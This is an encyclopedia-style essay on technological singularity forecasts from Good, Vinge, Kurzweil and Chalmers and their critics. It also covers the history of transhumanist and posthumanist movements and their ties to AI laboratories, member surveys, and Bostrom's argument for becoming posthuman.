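# Singularity forecasts and their relation to transhumanist and posthumanist thought

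## Singularity forecasts and the vocabulary of the posthuman

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast and too deep for present humans to foresee or control. In most versions of the forecast, it begins when a machine that can improve on its own design builds a more capable machine, which then builds an even more capable one. The series ends in a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The American mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the idea in 1983. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he predicted that the singularity would occur in 2045.

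Two schools of thought about the future of human beings, transhumanism and posthumanism, have developed alongside these forecasts. Transhumanists think that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Posthumanism is a looser term, which at least three groups of writers use for quite different positions. Some look forward to a successor to humanity, while others criticise a picture of the human being that they think was never accurate. The word "posthuman" usually means a being that was made by humans or descends from them, but is no longer human in its capacities or nature.

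### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from the British statistician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which many later writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He judged it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

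Good (1959) had raised the concern behind the proviso about docility in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. There he described the "explosion" and wrote that it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled a gap in the argument by explaining why a machine that designs better than humans do could design something better than itself. Humans designed the first machine, so it lies within the range of what human designers can achieve. A better designer can go beyond that range, and can therefore build something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it builds and to each one after that.

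Chalmers also stated the argument as three explicit premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, because engineers can keep improving most methods of building AI, such as writing a program or training a learning system. The third is that if there is AI of that sort, there will soon be superintelligence, which he described as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are wars and other disasters, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent the work.

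The argument depends mostly on its last premise, which in turn depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought opponents would do best to attack this thesis, and gave an example of how it might fail. Beyond some point, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, and then only 2.5 per cent in the one after. With a steady gain of 10 per cent, the forty-ninth generation passes a hundred times the starting level, which Chalmers mentions as a possible mark of superintelligence. If the gains halve each time, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting level. Good's conclusion requires that returns on self-improvement not shrink too fast, which his definition of an ultraintelligent machine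 does not guarantee.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks that the returns to research probably do shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. His most relevant example is Moore's law, the observed doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry sustained this doubling through enormous increases in labour and capital, while its research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad also warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue indefinitely. A well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would reach infinity in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

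Ideas in semiconductors did become harder to find, but research effort grew enough to outrun the difficulty for more than forty years. In Good's scenario, machines do the research, and each generation of them may be faster and more numerous. His premise is then that machine research effort will grow faster than the problems get harder. Whether it will is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for different parts of the work. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, splits Good's loop into three. AI systems could improve AI software, chip design, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a factory, and the group expects AI to take it over first. If returns in software alone shrink too fast for an explosion, improvements in chips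 could still make up the shortfall.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject separately, through a tribute that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958 to his late friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and how it was changing human life. He wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The brief remark does not mention thinking machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes it and observes that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind.

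Vinge introduced machines into the idea of the singularity, first in a one-page article in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, where he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Oliver Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, credits this passage with the first explicit link between the cosmologists' singularity and the technologists'. In physics, a singularity is a point at which matter is so concentrated that space curves infinitely. A black hole has an event horizon, past which no outside observer can see, and Vinge mainly borrowed this limit on what can be seen.

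Ten years later he gave the idea its full form in a paper for a NASA symposium. Its abstract announced that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He listed four ways in which this might come about:

1. Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
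3. The interface between a person and a computer becomes so intimate that the person counts as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three routes depend largely on computer hardware, whose steady improvement was Vinge's main evidence. Based on that improvement, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The third and fourth routes end with superhuman people, and Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building a mind from nothing. His forecast therefore left open whether the superhuman beings would be machines or enhanced humans.

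Vinge considered "superhumanity" the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-equivalent mind running faster, from a "strongly superhuman" mind, which differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. Humans trying to foresee what a strongly superhuman mind would do are in the dog's position. Vinge also rejected Good's hope of a docile machine, arguing that it would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

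He acknowledged that none of this might happen. The brain might have far more computing power than most researchers supposed, or the philosophers who denied that machines could think might be right. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

### Three claims under one name

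By the early 2000s, writers were using "singularity" to mean several things. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sorted these uses into three schools. The accelerating change school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technology builds on itself, so each period brings more change than the last. The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky identified with Vinge, holds that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything people now imagine. The intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop.

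Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. If AI research stalled for good just short of the human level while medicine, energy and materials kept improving faster each decade, change would accelerate without a horizon or an explosion. If biologists raised a few people to superhuman intelligence by a technique that worked only once, nobody else could tell what these people would do next, but no feedback loop would start. An explosion could begin after decades of slowing technical progress if a single research group built a machine that improved itself. An explosion also need not be unpredictable in every respect. Someone who could not have guessed the next move of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, might still have guessed that it would win.

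Yudkowsky also wrote that the three claims support one another in their modest forms but tend to conflict in their strong forms. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which the strong event horizon claim rules out. They also assume that progress will keep to its old curve when minds far faster than human minds do the research, which the strong explosion claim rules out. Evidence for one claim may also have no bearing on another. A chart of chip speeds supports accelerating change, but it neither supports nor refutes Good's premise about returns, even if the trend breaks.

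In a stricter sense, closer to the mathematical one, a singularity is a point where some quantity grows without limit. Chalmers shows how computing speed could reach such a point. Suppose that speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AIs take over the design. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings is complete after four years. This "speed explosion" is logically separate from Good's intelligence explosion, because a mind may become faster without becoming more intelligent. Physics rules out infinite speed, but Chalmers argues that the process might still go far beyond human capacity before it met a physical limit. He reserves "singularity" for Good's mechanism, with or without a speed explosion.

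### Kurzweil's law and the year 2045

Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance supplies tools for the next, so that technologies improve exponentially and the rate of improvement itself rises. In Edge's *The Singularity*, an online talk, he estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its beginning. Ten years at twice the initial rate, ten at four times, and so on to a final ten at 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years' worth, though the total is nearer 14,800 if the rate rises smoothly within each decade. The law does not define a unit for measuring "progress" in general, but Kurzweil's dated predictions rely on a measurable quantity, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys.

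Kurzweil sees Moore's law as only part of a longer curve of exponential growth in computing power. He treats the integrated circuit as the fifth technology to sustain this growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors. In an interview with the Computer History Museum (2013), he said he expected computers to become a billion times more powerful in 25 years, which means a doubling about every ten months.

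The year 2045 comes out of a short calculation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, from a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs it from the 2005 book. The first quantity is the computing power of humanity. Kurzweil puts a human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and rounds the population up to 10¹⁰:

10¹⁶ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁶ calculations per second for all human brains together.

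Next comes the computing power that the world adds in a year. He expects annual spending on computation to reach a trillion dollars (10¹²) by 2030, which is a billion (10⁹) purchases of $1,000 each. In the early 2030s, by his curve, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second:

10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, so that one year's new machines match all human brains.

By the mid-2040s the same $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as the whole human population:

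10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second, or a billion times the human total.

This calculation is the source of Kurzweil's claim that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". The billion is the number of thousand-dollar purchases in a trillion-dollar budget. Every quantity in the chain is a count of calculations per second, and Kurzweil uses the word "intelligence" only when he names the result. Whether computation is a fair measure of mind is a separate question that arithmetic cannot answer.

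Kurzweil's date is much more sensitive to the growth rate of computing power than to his estimate of how much computation a brain needs. If a brain needs a hundred times more than he thinks, the date moves by only three or four years, because on his curve computing power per dollar is by then doubling about every six months. But the curve also requires computing power per dollar to rise by a factor of a billion, or thirty doublings, between the early 2030s and 2045. At the two-year pace of Moore's law, those doublings would take sixty years and push the date into the 2090s.

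Another weakness is the choice of a billion as the threshold. Kurzweil says that the singularity begins when technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. AI Impacts objects that the book doesn't explain why this should happen when a year's output of machines exceeds all of humanity a billionfold, rather than in the early 2030s, when it draws level. It suggests that the figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. According to the publisher's description of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, people will connect their brains directly with AI and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold", still by 2045. This doesn't conflict with the earlier figure, because it compares people after the merger with people before it, not machines with humanity.

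### Humanism, transhumanism and three posthumanisms

A person can accept or reject a singularity forecast without deciding whether the outcome would be good. The movements in the table add views about what human beings are and what, if anything, ought to succeed them. The distinction that matters most for the singularity is Krüger's, between transhumanism and what he calls technological posthumanism. For transhumanists, he writes, humankind is what develops, by upgrading itself. Technological posthumanism, found in the roboticist Hans Moravec and others since the mid-1980s, holds that robots and artificial intelligences will carry evolution forward. On this view, human immortality inside a computer would be a welcome side effect.

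The remaining two posthumanisms come from philosophy and the humanities. Critical posthumanism is the tradition of Donna Haraway, N. Katherine Hayles and Rosi Braidotti, who question whether the separate, self-governing human subject ever existed. It doesn't depend on superintelligence, so it would still hold if every forecast failed. Speculative posthumanism, a term from the philosopher David Roden, is a claim about possibility and the limits of present knowledge, and it closely resembles Vinge's idea of an event horizon.

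| View | Central idea | Who or what the future belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Humanism | Value, agency and responsibility lie in human beings | Human beings, who use machines as tools |
| Transhumanism | Humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits | Humans who have changed themselves, perhaps until they are posthuman |
| Technological posthumanism | Artificial intelligences will replace humans as the carriers of evolution | Artificial intelligences, perhaps with simulated humans among them |
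| Critical posthumanism | The separate, sovereign human subject is a misleading picture | No single heir: humans, other animals and machines already depend on one another |
| Speculative posthumanism | Technology could produce beings whose lives present humans cannot judge in advance | Possibly such beings; nobody can yet say what they would be like |

Individual writers do not always fit one category. Many people call Kurzweil a transhumanist, and he describes the outcome as an intimate merger of humans with their technology, but Krüger counts him among the technological posthumanists. The 2045 calculation gives some support to Krüger's choice, because the biological part of the merger would contribute only about a billionth of the computing power that year.

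## How the forecasts and the movements joined

Kurzweil is hard to classify partly because the people who forecast superhuman machines and the people who wanted to improve human beings began as separate groups. Between the late 1980s and about 2010, the two groups came to share a mailing list, conferences and donors, some of whom later financed AI laboratories.

### Before there was a movement

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, thought that evolution was leading to a global consciousness, the noosphere, and finally to an Omega Point at which humanity would unite with God. The physicist Frank Tipler recast the Omega Point in terms of computation, arguing that intelligent life would spread through a universe that eventually collapses, and would process an infinite amount of information as the collapse neared its end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of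 Transhumanist Thought* (2005) reports that Tipler's idea never caught on among transhumanists and that it contradicts current cosmology, in which the universe expands for ever.

The later movement's name, "transhumanism", came from Julian Huxley, a British biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO. He proposed it as a name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole, "man remaining man, but transcending himself". The passage comes from a 1957 essay, though Bostrom dates it to a 1927 book. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, the sociologist James Hughes (2012) gives 1957 in his citation but, like Bostrom, places the coinage in the 1920s. Huxley was writing about undeveloped possibilities of human nature, and the passage does not discuss machines.

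Krüger traces transhumanism mainly to California in the 1960s and names three people who shaped it: the futurist FM-2030 (born Fereidoun M. Esfandiary), the psychedelic campaigner Timothy Leary, and Robert Ettinger, who proposed freezing the dead. California is only partly right, because FM-2030 taught at the New School for Social Research in New York that decade and Ettinger taught physics in Michigan.

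Ettinger's book *The Prospect of Immortality* (1962) started cryonics, the practice of storing a body in liquid nitrogen until medicine can repair the damage from freezing and the cause of death. The public largely ignored it, and two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. Leary summarised his programme as SMI²LE, for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension. FM-2030 used "transhuman" to mean a transitional human, someone whose way of life already points to a posthuman future. The signs he listed included prostheses, plastic surgery, constant travel and the rejection of traditional family values. Bostrom remarks that nobody explained why plastic surgery and frequent air travel should bring a person closer to posthumanity.

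These men wanted people to live longer and have greater abilities, and their plans did not depend on a machine that outthinks everyone. I. J. Good had described such a machine by the mid-1960s, but he was a statistician writing about computing.

### Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, gave these scattered interests an organisation. He had changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself always to improve. In 1988 he and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy*, a magazine named for the metaphorical opposite of entropy, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute. More also wrote what Bostrom considers the first definition of transhumanism in the modern sense. It covered philosophies that seek to guide people towards a posthuman condition, a goal well beyond Huxley's "man remaining man".

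The Extropians combined this aim with a strongly libertarian politics. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, described a group that wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. In Los Angeles, McClellan asked a young man called Jay Prime Positive what sort of body he would like after he had "uploaded" his consciousness. Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer by copying the structure of the brain. Moravec had described a procedure for it in *Mind Children* (1988), and Krüger credits him as the first scientist to do so in technical detail.

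The institute ran conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list probably mattered more. In the mid-1990s many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list. He admits the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but says the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in printed books or journals. He counts the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg among the more thoughtful regulars.

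In early 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views and to make the movement more academically respectable, without the "cultishness" that critics saw in the earlier gatherings. Its two founding documents were a short Transhumanist Declaration and a much longer FAQ. More than fifty people commented on drafts of the FAQ.

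### Krüger's separation thesis

Krüger argues that technological posthumanism was distinct from transhumanism, with different founders, interests and intellectual foundations. Its four main proponents, Moravec, Tipler, Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, reasoned from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and regarded a human being as one kind of information processor. Transhumanists were interested in smart drugs, life-prolonging diets, prosthetics and cryonics, which the four rarely mention. Krüger writes that before the early 2000s the four "did not refer to the transhumanist movement and its themes in any way".

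Krüger's date is years too late for Moravec, who had already referred to the movement in at least some way by contributing to its founding conference. His paper *The Age of Robots* (1994) appeared in the proceedings that More edited for the Extropy Institute's first conference "on TransHumanist Thought".

The Extropians had been reading the forecasters closely. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* lists ten books that cover the basics of extropian thought, including *Mind Children*, Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. In a published dialogue, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More names Moravec, Minsky, Vinge and "most recently" Kurzweil among the people who shaped his thinking. Krüger opens his article with a joking entry from an Extropian glossary, which assumes that readers already know the idea of the singularity and defines it as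 "the Techno-Rapture" and as a black hole in the Extropian worldview.

The reading list and More's acknowledgement are weaker evidence against Krüger than Moravec's paper is. They show only that the transhumanists took ideas from the forecasters. Krüger's claim is about what the four authors wrote, and they could have ignored a movement that admired them.

Kurzweil's case fits the thesis better, at least on timing. In 2001 he gave a keynote titled "The Singularity Is Near" at the Extropy Institute's Extro-5 conference, which the institute's *Support our future* presents as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against opponents of biotechnology and life extension. He used the same title for his book four years later, so a transhumanist audience heard the best-known singularity forecast well before it reached the general public.

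The difference in interests is also less clear than Krüger suggests. He notes that Kurzweil has written books of health advice since the 1990s and takes 150 vitamin pills a day in the hope of living to see the singularity. Diet and life extension are the practical concerns that are supposed to distinguish transhumanists. Krüger's thesis fits Tipler best, since Bostrom, himself a transhumanist, says that transhumanists did not adopt Tipler's ideas.

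Bostrom's 2005 history shows how far singularity forecasts and transhumanism had merged by then. Its section on AI, the singularity, nanotechnology and uploading includes Good and Vinge as part of the movement's past. Bostrom lists himself with Minsky, Moravec and Kurzweil among those who had given reasons to think that human-level AI could arrive in the first half of the twenty-first century. But he also writes that transhumanists hold "diverging views" about the singularity, and that their programme does not depend on it. Memory drugs, genetic screening of embryos and anti-ageing medicine could transform human life even if no machine ever improved itself. Bostrom had helped to found the movement and wanted universities to take it seriously, so he had a motive to avoid tying it to a single dramatic prediction.

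Krüger is right that the two traditions began separately, and his distinction still separates two hopes. The date he gives for their merging is about a decade too late for Moravec but roughly right for Kurzweil.

### From a mailing list to an institute

Yudkowsky turned the singularity from something to predict into something to build. He was on the Extropians' mailing list as a teenager. In November 1996 he wrote a letter, *Nanotechnology*, introducing "our happy group" to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. He wrote that other subscribers had talked about getting in touch but none had, apparently because the concept of actually doing something was foreign to them. He also told the stranger that technologies for enhancing intelligence were far more powerful than nanotechnology.

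In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his "Singularitarian Principles". He defined a Singularitarian as someone who thought superhuman intelligence highly desirable and worked to bring it about. According to Krüger, he brought an unusual solidarity to the transhumanist debate by insisting that anyone who wanted godlike powers must want them for every human being. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to pursue superhuman intelligence directly. He later decided that a superintelligence would be dangerous unless its makers first solved the problem of its goals, and the institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed its work accordingly.

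From 2006 the institute held the Singularity Summits, public conferences where AI researchers, futurists, investors and transhumanists spoke. According to Hughes, the institute's main backer was the billionaire Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Thiel was also the main funder of the Methuselah Foundation, which works on anti-ageing research, and paid for a project to build independent floating city-states. He therefore funded much the same mix of life extension, libertarian politics and AI that the Extropians' magazine had covered.

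Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis set up Singularity University in 2008 and launched it the following year at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, with backing from Google and other companies. Krüger says that it has no curriculum, degrees or research facilities, and mainly offers marketing and networking events. Hughes describes entrepreneurs paying tens of thousands of dollars to meet one another and investors. People could attend for the contacts without forming an opinion about Good's argument, but the organization made "singularity" a familiar word in the technology business.

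Hughes describes the rest of the organisational story as a takeover. He writes that the World Transhumanist Association had left the more apocalyptic message to others and was soon outflanked by a "millennialist spinoff sect", the Singularitarians. In 2009 they and the libertarians campaigned for seats on the association's board and pushed out the left. The association renamed itself Humanity+ that year. Hughes had been its executive director and was on the losing side, so his word "sect" and his account of Thiel's influence call for some caution. Bostrom's history supports only Hughes's starting point, that the movement's members disagreed about the singularity. It appeared four years before the board campaign, so it cannot confirm that the enthusiasts later gained ground.

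### Founders and funders of AI laboratories

The clearest link between these institutions and a present-day laboratory is the Singularity Summit of 2010. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, spoke there in the year they started the company. The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* (2021) that they used the occasion to meet Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors. Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in 2012, to work on machine learning and language processing, and bought DeepMind in 2014.

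Thiel was also among the donors listed in OpenAI's founding announcement of December 2015, along with Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In a February 2023 post, Altman, the company's chief executive, credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in artificial general intelligence, helping DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. By then, Yudkowsky wanted the laboratories to stop their work.

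Anthropic is linked to the movements through a funder, Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had donated to Yudkowsky's institute and invested in DeepMind before he led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

These connections were financial and personal, and people on both sides of the argument sometimes read too much into them. In 2010 a start-up aiming to build general AI had few places to look for capital, and a Summit full of people who already believed in the goal was an obvious one. That Hassabis and Legg went there shows that the Singularity Institute's circle helped to get the work started, but not that DeepMind's researchers wanted to upload themselves or expected an intelligence explosion. Altman's post goes further, because he describes an effect on people's beliefs and on a decision he took part in.

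### What the members believed

Founders and donors are a handful of people. For the ordinary membership there are surveys, most of them by Hughes. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views*, reports on polls of the World Transhumanist Association that drew more than 1,100 responses, about 45 per cent of them from the United States. One purpose was to find ten questions that people could use to test whether they were transhumanists. These are some of the questions that won the widest agreement in 2005:

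| Question, in shortened form | Yes |
|---|---|
| Do people have a right to use technology to extend their mental and physical capacities? | 95% |
| Will human progress come from human accomplishment and not from divine intervention? | 93% |
| Would it be good if people could become many times more intelligent? | 92% |
| Does your ethical code advocate the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial intellects and posthumans? | 81% |
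| Would it be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer? | 80% |
| Would you consider uploading if it was the only way to continue as a conscious person? | 78% |

Agreement with any five of the ten questions identified 96 per cent of the transhumanists in the survey. None of the ten is about the singularity or whether machines will surpass people. Hughes chose the questions because nearly everyone agreed on them, so the omission does not show that members rejected the forecast. But a person could pass the movement's own test of membership without holding any view on the subject. In the question about uploading, the only alternative was death, so many people who said yes may not have wanted to leave their bodies otherwise.

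On religion, 62 per cent described themselves as atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular and 24 per cent as religious or spiritual. Hughes (2006) wrote *Politics of the WTA* in answer to a complaint that the association was socialist. His figures for 2005 add up to 22 per cent for libertarians of various kinds, 17 per cent for socialists and 21 per cent for progressives, liberals and greens. Another 10 per cent chose "upwinger", FM-2030's word for people who think left and right are both out of date. Hughes later wrote that the left outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one in the surveys of 2003, 2005 and 2007, but the 2005 table gives 38 per cent against 24, which is closer to three to two. By either count, the libertarian image that the Extropians had given the movement no longer fitted most of its members.

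The association's next survey, released in January 2008, included a question closer to the singularity. In the critical commentary *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, Jesse Reynolds (2008) reports that almost a third of respondents expected new technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds takes this to mean that a large minority were happily promoting a disaster, but someone who expected a sudden and overwhelming change for the better might also have said yes. Roughly two-thirds of respondents did not say they expected such a change by 2040.

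Hughes (2013) asked about transhumanism and Singularitarianism by name in a later poll, reported in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*. Almost half of the respondents supported both to some extent, a quarter supported transhumanism alone and a third supported neither. About two in three of those who favoured transhumanism were therefore at least partly Singularitarians too, and hardly anyone was a Singularitarian only. The questions and respondents differ too much from those of 2008 to show a trend, but the pattern fits the history, since supporters of the singularity came very largely from people who already wanted to change the human condition.

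### The word in the hands of company heads

Vinge and Kurzweil expected the singularity to be decades away, and most people who talked about it were outside the large technology companies. In the mid-2020s, heads of AI companies began using the word to describe the present.

Altman opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, by saying that humanity was already past the event horizon and that "takeoff", the rise from roughly human to superhuman AI, had started. He then made dated predictions, including systems that produce novel insights in 2026 and robots that do useful work in the physical world in 2027. This reverses Vinge's metaphor of a limit on what people can foresee, since Altman claims to be past that limit and still predicts what comes next.

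Altman uses "gentle" to mean that the change arrives gradually. He says exponential progress always looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, and that people will adapt to each new wonder as they did to the last. This view fits mostly within accelerating change, one of Yudkowsky's three schools. It also includes some of Good's argument, because Altman describes researchers' use of AI to speed up AI research as an early, "larval" form of self-improvement. He also keeps the transhumanist hope that people will merge with machines, which he says will happen slowly.

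Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, went further in January 2026 and posted that "we have entered the Singularity". He gave no criterion, so the claim is hard to test, and it could mean only that AI was improving at a startling rate. The older definitions do not obviously support him. Vinge required superhuman minds, and Kurzweil a billionfold lead in computing power. Musk has a more definite connection with the tradition through Neuralink, a company he co-founded in 2016 that makes brain implants. He has said that people will need a direct link to computers to keep up with AI. Such a link is the third of the four routes that Vinge listed in 1993.

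## The transhumanist view: humans continue by changing

Transhumanists have long hoped that the singularity would let people add machines' abilities to their own, and that humanity would continue in a greatly altered form. Musk's wish for a direct link between brains and computers reflects this hope.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicts that after the singularity there will be no distinction between human and machine. He still calls that world "still human", because he defines being human as belonging to the species that inherently tries to reach beyond its physical and mental limits. On this view, replacing slow neurons with fast circuits is a characteristically human act. Kurzweil thinks that people who fear the loss of something vital are picturing the machines they know, which lack the subtlety of living things. He expects later machines to match and then surpass the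 best human traits.

The 2024 sequel keeps this position and describes the merger in more detail. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes Kurzweil on brain–computer interfaces that will extend the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud. In the Science Friday radio interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he says that the brain's limited size keeps people from getting smarter, and that the cloud has no such limit. He thinks the merger will feel much like thinking does now, except that answers will appear in the mind without any typing. He also expects medicine to add a year of life expectancy for every year that passes, starting between 2029 and 2035, so that many people now alive could reach the merger. He told TWiT, a technology podcast network, that the future would not be "us versus AI".

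Kurzweil defines humans by their drive to reach past their limits, but a machine that redesigned itself without end would be doing the same, so the trait cannot show that whatever emerges is human. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, shares Kurzweil's goal but rejects this kind of reasoning. He doubts that humans have a general urge to overcome limits, since people resisted many great inventions and often persecuted the inventors. Even if humans had such an urge, he writes, that would be no reason to think it good, because so much else in human nature is bad. He argues instead that posthuman lives could be better for the people who lived them.

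### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds anything a present human could reach without new technology. He considers healthspan (the ability to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. A vigorous 500-year-old with an ordinary mind would qualify, so the bar is much lower than superintelligence. He leaves aside whether such beings are feasible and what they would do to society. His argument runs roughly as follows:

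1. Most people already want longer health, sharper minds and better emotional lives, and societies spend heavily on medicine and education to get them.
2. The people best placed to judge these goods, because they already have a lot of them, usually want more.
3. Nothing suggests that further gains stop being valuable exactly where the present human range ends.
4. So some posthuman lives would probably be very good.
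5. A person could change enough to live such a life while remaining the same person and keeping their main commitments.
6. So becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive.

Bostrom's only data for the second premise are about long life. In one survey, 27 per cent of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. When a later question asked whether reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress, 64 per cent said yes. Bostrom suspects that people answer the first question with the attitude they think they ought to have, and the second more as if it were a real choice. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health.

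His evidence on cognition, which he admits is anecdotal, is that gifted musicians seem at least as keen as other people to become more musical. On emotion, he relies mainly on a comparison with children, who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. Adults may likewise be unable to see why feelings that their brains cannot yet produce would matter.

All these judges have experience only of the next small step. A healthy 90-year-old can say whether a ninety-first year is worth having, but has no special knowledge of a nine-hundredth. Bostrom accepts that new information could overturn the argument, and he adds a second one that does not rely on judges. Posthuman capacities would allow far more kinds of life than human capacities do, and he asks why the best ones should all fall within the small human range. He compares humanity to a tribe that has never left a narrow valley.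 The larger range must also include more kinds of terrible life. This is consistent with Bostrom's claim that some posthuman lives would be very good, but his argument does not help anyone choose among posthuman lives.

The fifth premise concerns whether the person who changes is the one who benefits. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, Bostrom's example of an ordinary man. But if Bloggs turned into Haydn, he would lose his memories, goals and personality, and might no longer exist to enjoy the result. Bostrom replies that a person who becomes posthuman can keep these things. He thinks identity is safest when the change adds capacities without removing old ones, happens gradually, and proceeds by steps the person freely and competently chooses. It also helps if people can still use their old abilities, keep their memories and many of their desires and relationships, and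 fit the change into their life story.

Growing up breaks some of these conditions. Adults have lost the infant's ability to learn a language without an accent, and they don't remember what being a small child was like, yet people don't think growing up is bad for children. Bostrom argues that any standard of identity strict enough to rule out becoming posthuman would also rule out becoming an adult.

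Bostrom gives a similar answer to the objection that what is good for humans depends on a human way of life, just as what is good for a clover depends on its being a clover. He replies that a clover has no interests beyond thriving as a clover, whereas a farmer can want to become a singer, and being a farmer now gives her no reason to remain one. He allows for exceptions, such as a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who does not want him to change.

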